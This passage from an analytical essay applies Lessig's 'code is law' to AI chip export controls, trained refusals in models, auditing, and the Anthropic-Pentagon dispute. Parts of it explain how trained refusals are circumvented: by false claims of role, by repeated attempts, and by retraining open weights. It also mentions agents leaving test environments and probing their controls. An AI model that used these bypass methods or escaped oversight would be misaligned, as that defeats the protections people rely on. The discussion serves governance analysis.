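Nvidia's main public objection is to remote shut-off. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips do not and should not have kill switches or back doors, because hackers and hostile states could exploit them. Sastry and colleagues share much of this concern. They warn that criminals, or even an AI system acting against its makers' wishes, might take control of a shut-off function, and they would consider one only where the expected harm from AI was extremely high.

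The objection is strong against licences but fairly weak against location checks. A chip that replies to a timed signal needs no off switch, and none of the methods in the Chip Security Act includes one. However, O'Gara and colleagues suggest that officials who knew where smuggled chips had gone might want to deactivate them, so Nvidia has some reason to fear that requiring location checks would lead to requiring off switches.

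O'Gara and colleagues propose several protections. Chipmakers could publish the mechanism's design so that buyers could see what it does, which is close to Lessig's demand that the public be able to inspect regulation by code. Chips could also accept only updates that several countries had approved. This would make it harder for one government to abuse the system, but it wouldn't help if the mechanism had a flaw, because every chip of that design would share it.

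The Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency developed in the 1990s, is a precedent. It encrypted telephone calls but let American agencies listen in once they had established their authority to do so. Worries about privacy and about weaknesses in the technology kept it from wide use. The FBI later sought similar access to encrypted messages through a proposal known as key recovery. In Taipei, Lessig warned foreigners that the proposal would affect them too. He argued that if American companies had to build such access into their products, they would export a means of control to every government.

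Lessig's warning is less alarming for AI chips than for encryption products. Key recovery would have exposed the private messages of anyone who used the product, whereas a location check reveals where a machine in a data centre is, and very few people own such machines. But licences seem worse for foreigners in one respect. Key recovery would have given each government power over people in its own territory, while a chip licence issued in Washington would give the American government power over computers in other countries, which a hospital or a ministry might depend on. Other governments could then reasonably demand to issue the licences for chips on their soil, and some would use that power against their own citizens, so Lessig's warning would apply indirectly.

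### Would foreign buyers go elsewhere?

A buyer who fears American control may prefer another supplier. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that export controls already reduce chip companies' revenue and encourage the countries they target to develop their own industry. When members of Congress moved in July 2026 to put the three chip measures into the defence bill, China's government called American restrictions a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

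O'Gara and colleagues reply that the checks could increase sales. If Washington feared that smugglers were moving chips through a third country, it might restrict all exports to that country, whereas reliable evidence of where each chip was would let honest buyers there keep buying. The American government took a similar step in November 2026, when it introduced licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. A Malaysian company might well prefer a location check to a licence requirement. The argument doesn't reassure buyers in China, but the controls are meant to keep them from buying the best chips anyway.

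### What if training needs fewer chips?

All of this assumes that powerful AI needs a great many advanced chips in one place. Sastry and colleagues give reasons why that may become less true. Each year, better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, and a dollar buys more computation. Specialised models can also need relatively little computation. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a hundredth as much as a model like GPT-4. Developers are also learning to spread one training run over several data centres.

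They answer that the most capable models will still need the most computation, because companies use every gain in efficiency to build something better. This is a persuasive case for using chips to watch the leading developers, but much less so for using them to keep one particular dangerous ability out of people's hands, since the computation needed for that ability keeps falling until chips that nobody monitors are enough. O'Gara and colleagues expect scattered training to cause the most trouble for attestation, because no single site would show the size of the whole run, and less for licences and location checks, which apply to each chip separately.

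### A chip in Malaysia, a user in China

A more immediate gap is remote access. A company in China can rent chips in a Malaysian data centre and use them over the internet. A location check would correctly show that the chips were in Malaysia, but it would not detect their use from China, which was what worried American officials.

Congress and the Commerce Department could not fix this by improving the signal, because what matters is who the customer is. A Federal Register rule from January 2026 already required applicants for certain chip export licences to list their remote users in China and several other countries, including users whose parent company had its headquarters there. A broader rule took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, said the rule would treat remote access more like physical shipments.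 BIS (2026) called the chips "super intelligence" technology.

The rule requires a licence when an exporter knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of chip speed used in export law. That is about 760 Nvidia H100s. The rule also covers chips whose use changes after they leave the United States. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

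This is direct regulation, and it depends on people to find out who owns a customer and on officials in Washington to punish anyone who knew and shipped the chips anyway. A chip could not do either job, because corporate ownership is a legal fact that doesn't affect how long a signal takes to return, which is what a location check measures.

The rule is about customers and doesn't require anyone to redesign a chip, but it may still change the architecture of data centres. It adds together the computing power of sites that share their work over a network, so an operator with several linked sites could cross the threshold even if no single site does. Morrison Foerster advises such operators to consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

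## AI models with built-in limits: when the code is trained, not written

Controls on chips affect who can run a powerful AI model, but not what the model will do for the people who use it. Developers therefore also build limits into the models. If you ask a commercial chatbot how to make nerve gas, it will usually refuse, even though nobody at the company has read your question. Here too, code seems to regulate behaviour as law does, but no programmer wrote the refusal. The developer trained a neural network on examples until it tended to refuse, and the network consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read as a list of rules.

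### Safety by design

Such limits follow the principle of safety by design, which holds that makers should build protection into a product before release and not rely on punishing harm afterwards. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, applies this principle to AI. Fines and prison sentences come too late if the harm is irreversible, as a loss of human control over AI would be. The essay therefore calls for developers to show before release that a system will not cross certain "red lines", much as the operator of a nuclear plant must show that an accident is extremely unlikely. It argues that regulators should set this standard even if nobody yet knows how to meet it. The essay supports a campaign, joined by more than 200 prominent people in September 2025, that asked governments to agree on red lines by the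 end of 2026.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, similarly told the US Senate in a statement that developers should have to show regulators that their systems are safe before releasing them. *Behavioral red lines highlighted for AI safety* (Gu, 2025) reports that he favours a list of forbidden behaviours because a general-purpose system can go wrong in so many ways that "safe" is hard to define, but people can write down some things it must never do.

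The law has gone only part of the way towards requiring limits inside the model. The EU's AI Act bans practices such as social scoring and subliminal manipulation, and state legislation in Texas, New York and California targets harms such as the manipulation of children. Among the essay's examples, China's rules come closest to requiring built-in limits, because companies that offer generative AI there must show that their models will not produce prohibited content on sensitive topics. That content includes a good deal of political speech, so the same method can stop a chatbot from explaining how to make nerve gas or from discussing a massacre.

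### The user and the model

A built-in limit constrains both the user and the model. The red-lines essay distinguishes what people must not do with AI (unacceptable uses) from what the system must not do even when told to (unacceptable behaviours). A ban on using AI for mass surveillance leaves the system able to carry it out, but a behavioural limit would make an AI agent refuse to track the neighbours' movements, even for a user who only wanted better home security.

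The essay doesn't cite Lessig, but his diagram can represent both cases. If the dot is the user, the refusal is part of the architecture, like a locked door. If the dot is the model, its training is the constraint.

Lessig now makes a similar division. An article on Harvard Law School's website describes a course on law and AI emergencies that he and Jack Goldsmith taught in autumn 2025. He separates "bad man" threats, in which people would use AI for bioweapons or massive fraud, from the "runaway threat" that people might lose control of very intelligent systems. He sounds less confident than he did in 1998, when he argued that engineers could rebuild the internet to suit other values. With AI, he says, we don't know what the risks are, how to control them or "even if we can control them".

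### Why a trained model is hard to audit

Judge, Nitzberg and Russell (2025) argue in *When code isn't law* that a trained model has no code of the kind an inspector would need. (Tim Wu's work of the same title is about people who use code to evade the law.) When a programmer writes an age check, an inspector can read the line that compares a date of birth with today's date. The developer of a language model chooses the data and the training method, and the model's behaviour then "emerges unpredictably from training". Regulators can't directly analyse that behaviour or audit it against a rule.

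Testing helps less with AI models than with other products. Engineers can learn a lot about other cars of the same design from a crash test, because they know which physical properties matter. A chatbot that has refused 10,000 dangerous requests may still answer the next one, because nobody knows exactly which features of a request it responds to.

Judge and his co-authors would nevertheless keep the traditional remedy of an expert agency, like those for aviation and nuclear power. They expect effective regulation to need a central authority, licences for developers, compulsory disclosures about training data and models, and the power to intervene quickly. These measures would contain the risks from today's opaque models. Meanwhile, they argue, governments should support research into provably safe systems, so that regulators could rely on formal verification, a mathematical proof that a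 system's behaviour satisfies a stated rule.

Software written by hand can also be opaque. In *Regulation by Software*, James Grimmelmann had already pointed out that Deep Blue's programmers did not fully understand the rule the chess program followed in choosing its moves. He also cited Alan Turing's proof that no general method can determine whether any given program will ever finish. But Deep Blue's programmers had written the rules of chess into it. An inspector could confirm, without understanding why it preferred one legal move to another, that it would never move a bishop like a knight. A language model has no separate part in which its developer has written down the limits, so Judge and colleagues are right that trained models create a new problem for auditors.

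A different reply is that regulators don't need to look inside the model. Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that governing a system requires only stating what it must, may and must not do, and then checking whether it complied. Courts treat people this way when they judge a driver's conduct without examining the driver's brain. This is a good answer for harms that a society can recover from and punish afterwards, but not for the irreversible harms that motivate the red lines.

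Formal verification is also difficult because a proof needs a precise statement of what it is meant to prove. According to the red-lines essay, "power-seeking" is hard to define because an agent might ask for more computing power just to finish a harmless task. Self-replication is easier to define because copying is an identifiable action, so one can imagine a proof that a system cannot copy itself to another machine. A proof that it will never help anyone make a biological weapon is much harder to imagine, since the same answer about growing microbes could help a weapon-maker or a brewer.

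### Writing the rules down instead

Developers could also write limits in ordinary code and put that code around the model, where an inspector can read it. Wiles tested whether a language model could do the writing. He gave GPT-4, in its version of January 2024, four short rules in English and asked it to translate them into executable code. Three of the four translations ran and looked correct but encoded the wrong rule:

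- One rule said that anyone who was blond or not wearing a tie had to leave the room. The code ordered everybody out, including a woman who wore a tie and was not blond.
- Another said that when a manager has a duty to do something, his secretary must note it in his diary. The code never checked whether the person was a manager.
- A third required satellites to stay more than 200 km from the International Space Station. The code measured distance along the Earth's surface, so it would have put a satellite 400 km directly above the station at a distance of zero.

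Wiles accepted all three at the time and noticed the errors only when preparing the paper. Four rules in a single session can't establish an error rate, and a model from January 2024 is a poor guide to current ones, which will translate better. The more lasting finding is that the code would have imposed duties on the wrong people without crashing or giving any other sign of trouble.

Some rules would be hard to code even with better translation. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes coded law for AI agents, cites Australian commentators who observe that only prescriptive rules go readily into code, and that a human must decide where a provision requires judgement. "Stay 200 km away" is prescriptive, whereas "do not help terrorists" requires judgement. A regulator therefore has an awkward choice between written code, which can be inspected but suits narrow rules, and a trained model,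 which can apply broad rules but cannot be properly inspected.

### A refusal compared with a filter

Grimmelmann described four features of software as a regulator: it follows rules strictly, it can be opaque, people can't ignore it, and it is prone to sudden failure. An ordinary filter that blocks any message containing a phrase on a list fits this description well. It blocks the phrase whether a novelist or a poisoner writes it. Users may never see the list, and they can't ignore the filter, but a simple misspelling may defeat it.

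A trained refusal is much less rule-bound. The network follows a rule in the strict sense that it calculates its output by fixed steps, but its developer hasn't decided each case in advance. The model responds to context, much as a judge does when deciding whether someone took reasonable care. Grimmelmann wrote that software leaves no room for pleas of special circumstances, because the only facts that count are those the programmer thought of. But chatbot users often make such pleas. A user might say that she is a nurse and needs to know which dose of a drug is lethal, and the model may then answer. This makes trained refusals less crude than filters, but it also lets users get round them by lying.

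A trained model's refusals are also more opaque than a filter's. A company can publish the list of what a filter blocks, but for a trained model it can publish only the policy it was aiming for, which may differ from what the model learned. The model can give a reason for refusing, but that reason may not be the real cause.

Whether people can ignore the limits depends on who runs the model. If the company runs it, a user has to get past both the filter and the model's refusals. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), a user can run the model without the filter and retrain it to stop refusing.

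Both written and trained limits can fail suddenly. A jailbreak, meaning a prompt that defeats a model's limits, can work for everyone who copies it. Aiersilan (2026), in *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care*, applies Lessig's slogan to medical AI but warns that it fits imperfectly, partly because the same input can produce different outputs. Repeating a request can therefore get past a trained limit, whereas repeatedly trying the handle of a locked door does not open it. If a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 1,000 times has a probability of 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once.

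In practice the two designs overlap, because many companies now use a second trained model as the filter.

### A lock or a norm?

For the user, a refusal is like Lessig's lock in that it takes effect when the user makes the request and nobody has to enforce it. Training the model seems closer to how a person absorbs a norm, or how Lessig's burned child learns to avoid fire. A developer rewards some answers and penalises others until the model avoids the penalised ones without further correction.

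The legal theorists Ződi and Bódig (2025) argue in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* that guidance is normative only if disobedience remains a practicable option. A golf cart that satellite positioning keeps on its path is not following a norm, because it can't leave it. A model that has learned to refuse usually still has the dangerous knowledge, which is why jailbreaks work, so by this test its limit is more like a norm. The comparison is imperfect because Ződi and Bódig have in mind people who choose how to respond to what others expect of them, and it is unclear whether a language model does this.

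Developers can build something more like a lock by leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model's training. Moonshot, a Chinese company, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government institutes had tested the previous model, K3, and found that its safeguards did not block offensive hacking. Moonshot planned to publish the new model's weights, after which nobody could recall the model, so the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data.

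The cuts had a modest effect. In Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81%, and K3 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The cuts therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. This is likely because attacking software takes many of the same skills as writing it, and Moonshot wanted a model good at programming. Removal might work better for knowledge that few ordinary users need, such as how to make a particular pathogen more dangerous.

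Anyone with the weights could also try to train the missing material back in, or use another model. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. A hacker can switch to it as easily as a visitor turned away by Pornhub could switch to XVideos.

### When the hackers are no longer rare

When Lessig made an exception for hackers in 1998, he assumed they were rare. In 2026, AI agents left the test environments their developers had placed them in.

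Lessig's assumption was reasonable when few people could defeat code and the law could punish those who did. An AI agent can have the same skill, its operator can run thousands of copies, and a prison sentence can't deter it. People who couldn't find a flaw in a program themselves can also ask an agent to find one. Lessig's remark that small controls are enough to direct large animals is less reassuring here, because an agent searching for a way to finish its task might test its controls more thoroughly than cows usually test a fence.

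Developers can also use agents to find and repair gaps, so code may still contain most systems most of the time. But they can no longer count on a weak barrier to hold just because few would bother to break it. What an agent tends to do when it finds a gap therefore matters more than it did, and so does the norm-like part of its training, even though that part is harder to check.

### Who may write the limits?

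A model with built-in limits could restore the chance of refusal that Lessig's single missile button would remove. But the company that trained the model would have decided when it refuses, and a government might well object to that.

In July 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the two sides then failed to agree on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two legal provisions, restricting the use of Claude by the military and by contractors on Pentagon work. In August 2026 a federal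 judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

The limits in dispute were terms of use. A customer can read such terms before signing, bargain over them or walk away. If the customer breaks them, the supplier can go to court, but the terms don't physically prevent the breach. A limit built into the model takes effect whether or not the customer agreed to it or knows about it. Contract terms are therefore closer to the visible kind of regulation that Lessig wanted.

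The government's case nevertheless relied partly on the nature of the model. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that the government's lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. Judge, Nitzberg and Russell use much the same premise to argue for public oversight of developers, whereas here a customer used it against a supplier. If nobody can audit a model, the Pentagon can't be sure what limits the company has trained into it, or will train into the next version. Press Rundown reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the appeals court's majority that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to regard Claude's continued integration into its systems as a national-security risk.

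At the appeal hearing, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that a government that doesn't trust a model can stop buying it, and that Congress requires agencies to consider milder measures like this first.

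The fear of hidden limits is reasonable, but it applies to every company that trains a model for the military, including one that has accepted all the Pentagon's terms. Dunbar's reply, even if it is legally sound, doesn't settle who should decide what military AI may do. "All lawful purposes" leaves the decision to existing law, which voters can influence but which may not yet cover what AI makes possible. Anthropic's terms would have covered two of those possibilities on a private company's judgement. Lessig's argument that the public should have a role favours a statute on autonomous weapons and surveillance, although he also doubted that Congress was fit to make such choices.

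Even a statute might not leave the choice entirely to people. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) compares building legal rules into AI agents with what Lessig called "law taming code", the use of law to make software easier to regulate. It points out that AI agents now write some of the code and some of the law, a complication Lessig did not face in the 1990s.
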